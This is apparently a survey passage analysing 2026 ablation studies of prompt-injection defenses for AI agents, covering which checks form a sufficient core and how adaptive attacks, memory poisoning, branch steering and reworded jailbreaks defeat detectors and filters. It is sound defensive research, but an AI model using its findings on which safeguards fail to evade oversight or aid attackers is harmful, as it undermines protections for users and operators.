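*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense against prompt injection with an adjustable strength. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, the defense reruns the agent with the same action history, but with outside text rewritten so that it works less well as an instruction. If the call doesn't reappear, the attacker's text probably caused it, and the defense blocks the call.

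The strength setting controls the extent of the rewriting. Level 1 turns structured data into ordinary sentences. Level 2 also turns commands into third-person statements, so an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text contains a request for one. Level 3 also weakens any claim that an action is needed to complete the task.

He and colleagues compared these levels and several other changes to the default design using GPT-4.1-mini and one type of attack, which tells the agent exactly which tool to call.

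| Version | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 12.17% | 76.47% | 69.57% |
| Level 2 (default) | 0% | 70.59% | 66.96% |
| Level 3 | 0% | 67.65% | 67.39% |
| Level 2, exact matching only | 0% | 64.71% | 63.04% |
| Level 2, no scheduling instruction | 0.43% | 67.65% | 64.35% |
| Level 2, agent acts on rewritten text | 0% | 61.76% | 54.35% |

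The exact-matching version removes the language-model judge, which can approve a call whose details differ slightly between the two runs. The scheduling instruction is to issue unrelated calls together, which keeps the runs synchronized. The last version has no comparison, and the agent works from the rewritten text.

Rewriting at level 2 is sufficient by itself to block this attack, and AttriGuard's other parts are there to help the agent complete its tasks. Attack success stayed at zero when either the judge or the comparison between runs was removed. Removing the scheduling instruction raised it to 0.43%, well below a 5% threshold. Of the changes tested, only lowering the rewriting to level 1 made the defense insufficient. He and colleagues conclude that "each core component of AttriGuard is necessary", but for blocking attacks, their results contradict this.

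The claim is easier to defend as a statement about the balance between security and usefulness, which is how He and colleagues explain it. Still, some of the differences are tiny. The percentages match whole-number counts out of 34 tasks and 230 attacks. If those were the sample sizes, the agent completed two fewer of the 34 tasks without the judge when no attack was present, and 0.43% was a single attack. The drop in usefulness from acting on rewritten text is clearer, since the agent completed its task in 125 of the 230 attacked runs, compared with 154 for the default.

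The three levels don't identify a core of rewriting steps either, because each level adds a step to the one before, so the experiment covers only three of the eight possible combinations. The change to third-person statements might be enough by itself, but nobody tested that. He and colleagues also do not claim a formal guarantee that higher levels always reduce the text's control over the agent.

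### Strengthening the attack

Levels 2 and 3 may differ in ways that a fixed attack is too weak to reveal. He and colleagues ran a stronger test on 61 cases, using a program that rewrites an injection after seeing how the defense reacts. They gave it up to 200 attempts per case, then up to 500. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the attack success rates were:

| Defense | Fixed attack | Up to 200 attempts | Up to 500 attempts |
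|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard, level 3 | 0% | 6.56% | 6.56% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.51% | 31.15% |
| MELON | 0% | 81.97% | 90.16% |
| PIGuard | 4.92% | 52.46% | 57.38% |

Three of the defenses look identical under the fixed attack but very different under the adaptive one. A core chosen using only fixed attacks could therefore include MELON, a detector that fails in most cases once the attacker can adapt.

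The attacker succeeded against AttriGuard in four cases (6.56%). Half of these successes took fewer than seven attempts, and 300 extra attempts per case added none. More attempts by the same program seem unlikely to help much, but a different kind of attacker might do better. He et al. chose level 3 for this test for a larger safety margin, so the result doesn't show whether the default level would resist the attacker as well.

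### When the dose changes more than one thing

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether safety declines as the software around a language model becomes more complex. This software, called scaffolding, may call tools, add a reviewer or split a task into parts. The study covers six models and four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 scored answers. It measures safe answers rather than blocked attacks, but its dose-response analysis also applies to defenses.

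| Scaffolding, from simplest to most complex | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| None, a direct call to the model | 75.9% |
| A loop in which the model reasons and can use simple tools | 75.1% |
| A second copy of the model that criticizes the answer | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce, which splits the question among several calls and combines the answers | 68.6% |

The rate barely changes over the first three rows, then falls by more than six points. A test for a trend was highly significant (p < 10⁻⁴⁹), but with so many answers, one large drop is enough to produce that result. The test shows that the two ends differ, but the individual points are needed to tell whether each increase in complexity makes the model less safe.

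The last row also differs from the others in kind. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually failed to pass the answer options to the calls that worked on each part. In traced runs, option markers appeared in 75 of 150 original prompts but in only 8 of 423 prompts to those calls. According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about an earlier version of the study, restoring the options recovered 40% to 89% of the loss. Complexity was a poor label for the dose because much of the drop came from the missing options. The same mistake is possible when testing a defense if removing a third layer also changes the format of the remaining layers' input.

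On questions that test sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, even though Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with it and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

Another experiment in the study varies a more consistent dose, how strongly a prompt tells the model to reconsider its answer. According to the post, stronger instructions to look for bias made answers steadily worse on a benchmark of social bias, with losses ranging from 2.3 points for Opus to 22 for Mistral. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions improved answers on a benchmark of common misconceptions. The post's explanation is that reconsidering overturns correct answers where a model already does well and catches errors where it does badly. Gringras calls these results purely descriptive, but they suggest that an instruction to review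 an answer is not a monotone check.

### Deleting part of a neural network

Researchers who study the inside of language models face a version of the masking problem. When they delete a component, such as a neuron, they find that the model's behavior partly survives because other components seem to compensate, an effect they call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of this self-repair is an illusion that comes from measuring only one dose, meaning one degree of weakening.

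Their main experiments ask four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether a statement is true or false. Every prompt has a partner that makes the opposite claim in the same words except for one fact. In each model, one or two neurons account for slightly more than half of the verdict. Suppose such a neuron has activation a on a prompt and a′ on its partner. Let m be the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives the dose

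λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it carries no information about the answer, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite prompt. Unlike in the earlier examples, a lower λ means a stronger intervention.

Researchers usually delete a neuron by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. Neither method gives every prompt the same dose, as three invented pairs with an overall average of 4 show:

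| Activation on the prompt, then on its partner | Dose when set to 0 | Dose when set to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 5, 4.5 | −19 | −3 |
| 6.5, 0 | −1 | 0.23 |

Setting the neuron to zero removes the signal only if the midpoint is zero. In these pairs it reverses the signal, and in two of them it goes beyond the opposite prompt's value. Using the average works better overall, but the dose becomes extreme when the two activations are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. A third common method copies the activation from a randomly chosen prompt. In a balanced set of true and false statements, this is about equally likely to leave the signal almost unchanged or fully reverse it.

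Ahmad and colleagues measured the effect of averaging on two attention heads, components that move information between words, in the much smaller GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The median dose was close to 0 for both heads, as intended, but 8% of the prompt pairs for one head and 40% for the other received doses outside the range from −1 to 1. They limit their claims to that range, so a single averaged ablation mixes cases where their account applies with cases where it may not.

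### What looks like self-repair

One explanation of self-repair is that a backup component switches on when the main one fails. In that case its contribution should stay flat as the main signal weakens, then rise past some point. Ahmad and colleagues propose instead that the other component responds to the main signal all along. Its contribution to the correct answer, E, then follows a straight line:

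E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the part of a component's contribution that doesn't depend on the main signal, and γ is the strength and direction of its response to that signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning that it pushes against the main signal. For one neuron in Mistral, "own" is about −0.39 and γ is about −0.40. With the model intact, this neuron contributes −0.79, so it opposes the correct answer. Its contribution is −0.39 at a dose of 0 and about zero at −1. The contribution rises after a deletion because part of the signal the neuron was opposing is gone, but someone who measured it only before and after might conclude that the neuron was compensating for the deletion.

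Across the four models, Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components that could receive the main signal. Of these, 68 responded reliably; 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at the half steps with a median error of about 9% of each component's range. Deletion also has a known side effect, in which the model rescales the signals that remain, but this explained at most 4.5% of the change in the components they checked.

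The study of GPT-2 Small used components that other researchers had already identified. Of ten heads that could receive the main signal, seven followed the line. All seven were counterweights, and earlier researchers had labeled five of them as backups. One exception had a curved response, apparently because it received the signal through another head. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled the intermediate head too, the response became nearly straight. This revealed a relationship that changing one part had not, as removing two overlapping checks together can.

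The evidence supports a steady response more strongly than an exactly straight line. Joining the measured points on either side predicted the half steps better than the fitted line did, and a slightly curved line did better still. The response usually levels off beyond a dose of −1. The main task is also narrow, with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose effect on words about truth was easy to read. They acknowledge that they haven't ruled out components that are inactive in the intact model and switch on only after a deletion. They suggest that a similar effect might explain why refusals partly return after researchers remove the internal signal behind them, but they haven't tested this.

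The logs of a layered defense can mislead in a similar way. If A runs first in the five-check defense, the log shows B, C and D blocking nothing until A is removed. Each then starts to block an attack, as if it had been activated to replace A, although its rules have not changed.

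## What have ablations of AI agent defenses found?

Leave-one-out ablation, the usual method, identifies a core of a monotone defense in one special case, when the full defense is sufficient and removing any single check makes it fail. The full defense is then the only core.

All six studies in this section are from 2026. In each, the developers tested their own defense, and in four they also wrote the attacks for the ablation.

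### Separate coverage: one attack for each check

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) describes AEGIS, a system for monitoring AI agents on shared supercomputers. An agent there has all of its user's permissions, so an attacker who hijacks it doesn't need to break in anywhere. AEGIS records which files the agent opens, which addresses it contacts and which programs it starts, and compares these actions with rules derived from the agent's task. Four specialized checks supplement the basic file-path rules. They cap the volume of data, flag access to sensitive files, look for one agent passing data to another through shared files, and search tool outputs for known injection patterns.

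The ablation tested AEGIS on four attacks. With all four checks on, it detected every attack. When any one check was turned off, it missed only the attack matched to that check. With all four off, the path rules detected nothing. For these attacks, all four checks are therefore necessary and form the only core, with a margin of 1.

Much of this follows from the choice of attacks. If there are four attacks and each can be detected only by a different check, removing any check must lose a quarter of the detections, so the 25-point drop reflects the number of attacks and not the importance of the check. If the test had included 16 more attacks, each detectable by several checks, each removal would have lowered the detection rate by 5 points, and an operator with a 5% threshold could have dropped any one of the checks. With a threshold of zero, all four would stay necessary however many attacks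 were added, because each would still be the only check that detects one of the original attacks. The ablation thus shows that each check detects at least one attack that the others miss.

The ablation by Li and colleagues doesn't show that attacks are typically caught by only one check. They ran it in a simulation because the checks in the deployed system overlap. On real hardware, three of the four attacks usually triggered more than one finding. An attack hidden in a shared file, for example, broke both a path rule and a network rule, so removing one check might have changed nothing. The ablation is also hard to reconcile with another simulated test, in which a compromised tool that gave the agent hidden instructions set off seven findings across several kinds of rule. In the ablation, the matching attack escaped as soon as the pattern search was off, probably because that version was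 built to trigger only that check.

AEGIS also detects attacks after they have begun. In the simulated coverage test, all four attacks leaked between 50 and 521 bytes. If any leak counted as a successful attack, the full defense would have failed every time, so these four checks are a core for detecting the attacks but not for blocking them.

### Overlap: when another check still blocks

Zingrillo and colleagues present a defense called COBRA alongside their branch-steering attacks. A trusted model writes the agent's whole plan, including its branches, before the agent sees any web page. It also attaches limits to each branch, such as which sites the agent may contact. A separate model reads the screen but cannot change the plan, and proxies block any web request or tool call that exceeds the limits.

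The researchers tested the complete defense on their own benchmark, STEER-Bench, and no attack succeeded. They then switched off nine components one at a time, each time running only the attacks aimed at that component. The last column below is calculated from their percentages.

| Component switched off | Attacks | Success rate | Attacks still blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on values in web requests | 26 | 100% | 0 |
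| Limits on destinations | 24 | 100% | 0 |
| Limits shared by web requests and tool calls | 72 | 100% | 0 |
| Updating of permissions between branches | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Checks on tool calls | 15 | 67% | 5 |
| Detection of altered site or tool descriptions | 5 | 80% | 1 |
| Separation of the plan from page content | 9 | 67% | 3 |
| Rules on where important values may come from | 33 | 55% | 15 |
| Combined limits in nested branches | 5 | 80% | 1 |

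In four rows, no other check blocked any of the attacks. In the other five rows, 25 attacks failed even without the component meant to stop them, which Zingrillo and colleagues attribute to other checks in COBRA. They do not identify which checks blocked each attack. Doing so would require further tests that remove components in pairs.

If no attacks may get through, all nine components are necessary, because removing any one of them lets some through. The answer is less clear with a threshold of 5% of all 199 attacks. Removing the detection of altered descriptions lets through four attacks from its own suite, or 2% of the total, and so does removing the combined limits in nested branches. An operator could perhaps drop both, but only if this let through almost no attacks from the other suites. The ablation doesn't test that, because it removed each component only for that component's own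 suite. A complete leave-one-out test would run all 199 attacks after every removal.

Zingrillo and colleagues tested two of the protections separately on OS-Harm, a public benchmark. Its 51 prompt injections all failed against COBRA, but they also failed against a simpler system that separates the plan from page content and has none of COBRA's proxies, so this test couldn't show whether the web proxy had any effect. To measure the proxy alone, the researchers attached it to an agent that had no trusted plan and was told to obey injected instructions. The 21 attacks that make unauthorized web requests all succeeded without the proxy, and none succeeded with it.

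For those 21 attacks, the plan separation and the proxy are each a core of one check. The other 30 use channels that the proxy doesn't inspect, such as email, so of the two, only the plan separation is a core for all 51. The same separation does little to stop branch steering. On the STEER-Bench cases that the simpler system could run, 89.5% of attacks succeeded.

### Checks that the attack sample cannot distinguish

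The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) tests a runtime that checks each operation an agent requests in an MCP setup. A script issues the requests, so the results don't depend on whether a model falls for an attack. The complete runtime blocked all 18 attacks in the main test set and completed all 25 harmless tasks.

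Liu made 16 copies of the source code, removed a different mechanism from each, and ran the full test set on each copy. Nine removals let attacks through. Removing the check that compares each request with the caller's permissions let through six attacks, and the other eight removals let through one or two each. The nine counts add up to 18, the total number of attacks. If no attack was counted twice, each attack was blocked by exactly one check. Those nine checks would then be the only core for this test set, although Liu did not test them without the other seven.

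Those seven removals let no new attack through, so a search for a core on this test set would have discarded all seven mechanisms. Liu therefore wrote extra test cases, called witnesses, each of which isolates one check by keeping the rest of the request legitimate. In one, the caller's description of a resource doesn't match the resource the tool would actually open. If the runtime relies on the description, it performs an unauthorized read. In another, the caller has permission to write, but nobody has approved this particular write. Without the approval step, the write goes ahead.

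Six of the seven removals changed the result of at least one witness. The exception was removing the audit log, which only records decisions and so is not a check in the sense used here. Adding the witnesses to the attack class could raise the number of necessary checks from 9 to 15. As with the attacks in the AEGIS ablation, whoever wrote the witnesses knew which check each one was meant to expose. The witnesses show that an attacker could exploit each gap, but they don't measure how often attackers would do so.

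Removing the approval step also left three attacks without a result, because they try to misuse an approval request and the altered runtime never issued one. Liu records these trials as uncertain. Counting every run without harm as a block would have wrongly credited the defense with stopping these attacks.

### Order: when an earlier layer leaves nothing to block

In *MutMem*, the attacker plants false passages in an agent's memory to make it give a chosen wrong answer. The test used 100 questions with five planted passages each. It added three layers of defense in a fixed order:

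1. Signed labels mark suspicious passages, and retrieval treats the marked passages as untrusted.
2. A query check looks for passages written to match the question being asked.
3. A withholding step keeps marked passages out of the text that the model reads.

| Layers on | Questions with a planted passage in the top five results | Correct answers under attack | Correct answers with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
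| None | 94 of 100 | 40% | 71% |
| Labels | 0 of 100 | 65% | 68% |
| Labels and query check | 0 of 100 | 71% | 68% |
| All three | 0 of 100 | 69% | 69% |

The first two rows are enough to identify a core. Labels alone kept every planted passage out of the top five, while the system with no layers failed almost every time. At a 5% threshold, the labels are therefore a core of one check for this sample. The detector behind the labels was calibrated on the same 100 questions, so the result is weak evidence about new attacks.

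This ablation covers only four of the eight possible subsets of the three layers, and it never tests the other two layers without the labels. The query check might also have been sufficient alone. If so, starting with it would have made the labels look useless. The withholding step was never used because there were no marked passages to withhold.

The last three rows also show how much a model's answers can vary by chance. The model received the same prompts in all three configurations, for all 200 attacked and unattacked runs, but its accuracy under attack was 65%, 71% and 69%. A reader with only the table might wrongly credit the query check with the six-point gain.

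### Partial sufficiency: a study of every combination

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) divides its defense into three groups of checks and reports attack success for all eight combinations. The agents ran on GPT-5.6-Terra.

- *A-Guard* works inside each agent. A language model looks for injected instructions and for sensitive tool calls that don't fit the user's request.
- *Deterministic checks* apply fixed rules about which agents may contact each other, in what format and with what capabilities.
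- *Semantic checks* use a language model to compare messages with written policies for each agent's role.

ACIArena and TAMAS are benchmarks of attacks on groups of agents. AgentLeak and OmniLeak test for leaks of private data, ASB tests whether attacks can make an agent use a malicious tool, and OverThink plants decoy text that causes a model to do unnecessary reasoning. The table gives attack success in percent.

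| Checks on | ACIArena | AgentLeak | ASB | OmniLeak | OverThink | TAMAS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 23.1 | 44.6 | 0.1 | 34.5 | 7.6 | 27.1 |
| Deterministic | 22.3 | 22.8 | 44.7 | 0.2 | 33.4 | 7.3 | 26.4 |
| Semantic | 12.0 | 5.7 | 36.6 | 0.1 | 34.6 | 2.0 | 21.7 |
| A-Guard | 23.8 | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Deterministic, semantic | 11.1 | 5.0 | 38.9 | 0.2 | 34.8 | 2.5 | 22.0 |
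| A-Guard, deterministic | 22.2 | 11.0 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| A-Guard, semantic | 12.0 | 4.4 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| All three | 11.0 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

Because all eight combinations were measured, a reader can find the core for any threshold. With a threshold of 8% for the overall rate, the core is A-Guard alone. At 6%, it is A-Guard with the semantic checks, and at 5%, it is all three groups. The 5% result is uncertain because the rates with and without the deterministic checks are 4.8% and 5.1%, each with a margin of error of at least half a percentage point.

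The core also changes from one benchmark to another. With a 5% threshold, A-Guard alone is the core for OverThink, and the semantic checks alone are the core for TAMAS. OmniLeak needs no checks, because this model resists nearly all of its attacks without them. ACIArena and ASB have no core, since even the full defense lets through 11.0% and 13.2% of attacks. The best AgentLeak results are too close to the threshold to tell whether it has a core.

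The overall average depends heavily on benchmark sizes. OverThink contributes 2,324 of the 6,615 attacks, and A-Guard blocks essentially all of them, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the overall improvement from A-Guard alone. If each benchmark counted equally, the full defense would let through an average of 5.3% of attacks, above the 5% threshold.

The deterministic checks made little difference in any combination, but the attacks may rarely have broken the rules that these checks enforce. In one TAMAS case, a request to prepare a quiz for one student grew into a request for every student's records. A-Guard and the deterministic checks allowed it, and only the semantic checks blocked it.

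The complete table doesn't rule out a smaller core, because Kachuee and colleagues switched A-Guard's three detectors on or off together, and some of them may be unnecessary. The ablation also covers only one model. With Grok-4.3, the full defense let through 8.8% of attacks, so the defense would have no core at a 5% threshold.

### When the full defense already fails

A different problem appears in the ablation by de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*. Their agent scores options in financial tasks, while safeguards outside its control decide which options a person sees. An attack succeeds if the agent biases that selection or its presentation without triggering a block. The study crosses five attacks with changes to the safeguards, some of which remove a safeguard and others of which tighten one or reveal its settings to the agent. These are the overall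 results for the full defense and the five removals:

| Safeguard removed | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 45.3% |
| Limit on the spread of scores | 49.3% |
| Diversity rule for the options shown | 57.3% |
| Quota for less favored options | 45.3% |
| Check on how options are presented | 48.0% |
| Circuit breaker that halts after repeated faults | 48.0% |

The full defense fails any sensible threshold, so if it is monotone, it contains no core. None of the removals explains much of the attack success either. The percentages match counts out of 75 runs (15 tasks under five attacks), so removing the diversity rule raised the number of successful attacks from 34 to 43. A simple two-proportion test of that difference gives p ≈ 0.14.

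The type of attack mattered far more. Inflating the scores of a favored option succeeded 83.3% of the time, and setting scores just above the cutoff succeeded 74.8% of the time. Changing the order of the options never worked.

The inflated-score attack seems to have beaten the full defense on every task, including the limit on the spread of scores, which is meant to stop it. The attack's published average success rate is 83.3%, but two of the 12 configurations with reported results had requirements so strict that they blocked everything. If the attack succeeded every time in the other ten, its average would be 10/12, or 83.3%, and the other published averages also fit this reading.

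Removing that limit cannot have made this attack more successful, although de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz cite the removal as evidence that the limit is needed against it. The small overall rise must come from other attacks or chance. As with BARBICAN's classifier, it would help to count how many decisions the limit changes while it is on.

### What each study could identify

Only one of the six studies tested every subset, and it tested groups of checks rather than individual ones. The entries in the last column assume a monotone defense and apply only to the attacks tested.

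| Study | Single removals | Single checks alone | All subsets | Core it could identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | No | All four specialized checks, for detection |
| Zingrillo and colleagues | Yes, each on its own attacks | Two, on OS-Harm | No | All nine components at a zero threshold; plan separation alone on OS-Harm |
| Liu | Yes, on the whole test set | No | No | Nine necessary checks, not tested without the rest |
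| *MutMem* | Only the last layer | Only the labels | No, four of eight | The labels, but not whether other cores exist |
| Kachuee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, for three groups | A core of groups for any threshold the full defense meets |
| de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz | Yes | No | No | None, because the full defense is insufficient |

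## Does a core hold against attacks that were not tested?

The cores in those studies apply only to the attacks that the developers ran. A claim that a core T "blocks" attacks can mean three different things:

- T blocks the attacks in the sample.
- T blocks the whole attack class on average, so few attempts succeed across the mix of attacks that real attackers use.
- T blocks an attacker who knows which checks are on and picks the attack that works best against them.

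Let h(T, a) be the chance that attack a succeeds when only the checks in T are on. The first claim limits the average of h(T, a) over the sample. The second limits its average over the attack class, with common attacks counting for more. The third limits the worst case:

max h(T, a) ≤ τ, taken over every attack a in the class.

The attacker chooses after seeing T, so the attack with the highest success rate may differ from one subset to another. A subset that meets the worst-case condition also meets the average condition for any mix of attacks, but a subset can meet the average condition and fail the worst-case one. In the five-check defense, for example, {B, C} is sufficient on average at a 40% threshold, but an attacker who knows that A and D are off will use attack 3 every time and always succeed. In the worst case, then, {B, C} is insufficient at any threshold below 100%, and the only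 cores are {A} and {B, C, D}.

A test of 59 runs with no successful attacks supports a 5% limit on the average success rate if the sample resembles the attacks that will occur. It gives little information about the worst case. Suppose a class contains 1,000 equally common attacks and T blocks all but one of them. The average success rate is only 0.1%, and a random sample of 59 has about a 6% chance of including the unblocked attack, but an attacker who finds it succeeds every time.

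Search methods such as one-pass deletion still work with the worst-case condition, as long as adding a check never helps any single attack. But testing each subset takes much more work, because it requires a new attempt to defeat that subset. A reliable attack proves that T is insufficient, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that T is sufficient, because the attacker may have missed an attack that works.

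### Why the smallest core can be the wrong choice

If a fourth attack that only E blocks is added to the five-check example, both original cores fail to block it. Neither core includes E, because the original three attacks can be blocked without it. If all four attacks are equally common, a quarter of attempts get past either core. An attacker who knows that E is off can succeed every time by using the fourth attack.

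A new attack can also defeat the smallest core and leave a larger one intact. Suppose A is a classifier that recognizes the wording of all three attacks, while B, C and D are rules that each forbid one harmful action. If the attacker rewords attack 1 so that A misses it, {A} fails, but {B, C, D} still holds because the reworded attack attempts the same action that B forbids. A search for the smallest core favors checks that cover many of the sampled attacks. If such a check relies on a feature that the samples happen to share, changing that feature can remove all of that coverage at once.

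Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured such effects in a stack of seven safeguards around a chat model. With only a filter that looks for improbable strings of text, one family of attacks never succeeded and another succeeded 72% of the time. Without any safeguards, the rates were 32% and 74%. The filter alone is therefore a core against the first family, but it barely reduces the second family's success rate.

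The strongest safeguard was a separate model that classifies prompts and answers. It lowered the main attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different attacker using a thirtieth of the search effort succeeded 19% of the time. If the threshold is a 5% success rate, the classifier alone is sufficient against only the main attacker.

Testing safeguards separately does not give the worst case for a combination either. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the other six safeguards one at a time, 47% of the harmful requests got past every one. When they attacked all six together, 57% got through. Part of the gap probably arises because some searches for an attack fail by chance, and the 47% includes a request only if all six separate searches succeeded. An experimenter can combine results from single checks when the attacks are fixed, but has to test the assembled subset when the attacker adapts.

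### Which threats a phrase filter and a rate limit close

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested four small servers that imitate applications built on a language model. The first had no defenses. The second had a filter that refuses prompts matching any of eight phrase patterns. The third had budget controls, which limit the length of answers, the choice of model and the number of requests per second. The fourth had the phrase filter and the budget controls, plus a login requirement for the list of tools and a filter that removes credentials from text.

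A scanner sent each server 17 test prompts and requests, covering five risks from a list maintained by the security community OWASP. The table counts the signs of vulnerable behavior the scanner found. One prompt can produce several signs because the scanner sends it to several addresses.

| Threat | No defenses | Phrase filter | Budget controls | Both, plus two more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, which make a model ignore its rules | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
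| Disclosure of sensitive data | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools exposed without a login | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the developer's instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

On these counts, the phrase filter looks unnecessary. The budget controls alone removed everything except the exposed tools, so they would probably form a core with the login requirement, although Maiorano didn't test that pair. But budget controls don't recognize jailbreaks. The scanner sent its requests quickly from one address, and the limit of five per second blocked many of them before they could reveal anything. When Maiorano slowed the requests in a second test, the budget controls blocked none of 60 prompts. A core based on the first test would therefore have depended on attackers sending requests as quickly as the scanner did.

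In the second test, Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote five rewordings of each prompt. The phrase filter blocked 4 of 20 original jailbreaks (20%) and 5 of 100 reworded ones (5%). Of the prompts meant to leak the developer's instructions, it blocked 2 of 8 originals and none of the 40 rewordings. The server with all the defenses did no better, because its other controls do not screen the wording of chat prompts.

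The filter's coverage fell more between the two tests than it did from rewording. The filter removed every jailbreak finding in the first test but blocked only a fifth of the original jailbreaks in the second. Five of the six jailbreak prompts in the first test used a trick that one of the filter's eight patterns describes, so the filter suited that sample unusually well. The comparison is rough because the first test counted vulnerable behavior and the second counted refusals.

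Two of Maiorano's other conclusions need more evidence. The paper describes budget controls as resistant to rewording, but in the slowed test they blocked nothing before or after rewording. It also reports that putting a real Gemini model behind the defenses added no measurable protection. However, the test detected refusals only by the filter's own phrase or an error code, so it would have missed any that Gemini worded differently.

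### A simple defense and four weak benchmarks

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, placed two language-model "firewalls" between an agent and its tools. The Minimizer removes unnecessary data from what the agent sends to a tool, and the Sanitizer rewrites what the tool returns to remove planted instructions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that use tools, they tested every combination with GPT-4o:

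| Firewalls on | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Minimizer | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Both | 0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |

The Sanitizer is the only core at a 5% threshold, and adding the Minimizer makes the agent complete fewer tasks. Attack success with the Sanitizer was 0% on τ-bench and at most 0.3% on InjecAgent, which seems to support using the Sanitizer alone. On Agent Security Bench it was 16.3%, the lowest of the defenses compared, although Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security on all four benchmarks. They attribute the remaining successes to the benchmark's scoring, which counts any use of an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even if the tool does something harmless.

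Bhagwatkar and colleagues mainly conclude that the benchmarks are too weak to tell good defenses apart. They also found errors in both directions. Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to those the agent selected for a task. When they let an undefended agent choose all its tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information that the agent needs for its task, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. InjecAgent doesn't measure task success at all.

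Bhagwatkar and colleagues then ran a staged test on one part of AgentDojo. They started with existing attacks, moved on to harder fixed ones, and finally used attacks designed with knowledge of the defense and adapted to its responses. They ran each later stage only on cases where the earlier attacks had failed.

| Defense | Existing attacks | Added by harder attacks | Added by the adaptive attacker | Total |
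|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

At a 5% threshold, the Sanitizer alone is sufficient against the existing attacks but not against the harder fixed attacks. The staged test did not include the Minimizer, so we don't know whether the two together would have held up better. A developer who had dropped the Minimizer after the first table would have had no evidence about whether it helped against the harder attacks.

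Many other defenses do much worse against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against most of the 12 published defenses it covers, though most of the 12 had reported rates near zero. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defense, attack success against the PIGuard detector rose from 0% to 28% on GPT-4o-mini. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports rates of up to 50% against defenses that had done well on fixed attacks, though on only 40 cases from a subset already known to be vulnerable.

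### Protection that does not depend on recognizing attacks

Some checks limit how an agent may use text, without trying to tell whether the text is malicious. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a defense for an agent's long-term memory. Suppose a web page falsely claims that a user's team has approved a product. An ordinary agent might store this as the team's decision and recommend the product weeks later. SAFE-Mem also stores the claim, but lets the agent use it only as a report of what the page said.

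The system ranks claims by how much they may influence the agent: description, attribute, preference, rule, permission. Each claim c has a kind κ(c), which a language model assigns, and an authority α(c), which depends on where the claim came from. A web page has only description authority, the lowest level. The claim's effective level is

λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c)).

A language model assigns the user's request q a required level u(q) without access to the stored claims. The agent receives a claim c only if its level λ(c) is at least u(q). For example, a claim stored as a description is available when the user asks what the page said, but not when the user asks which product to buy, because that question requires a preference. A separate scope check prevents one user's authority from extending to another user.

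Li, Kang and colleagues tested SAFE-Mem against attackers who know its design by rewriting every attack in a memory benchmark in four ways, each aimed at one part of the design. The table gives the original attack success rate and the highest rate after rewriting.

| Model | No defense, original | No defense, rewritten | SAFE-Mem, original | SAFE-Mem, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8% | 63.4% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
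| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9% | 30.9% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1% | 48.9% | 1.9% | 2.2% |

The rewriting helped the attacker considerably against undefended agents but added at most 1.4 points against SAFE-Mem. Outside text did not rise above description level in any run. However, the rewrites followed fixed templates and did not change when an attack failed. The results therefore cover an attacker who knows the design, but they may not include the worst case.

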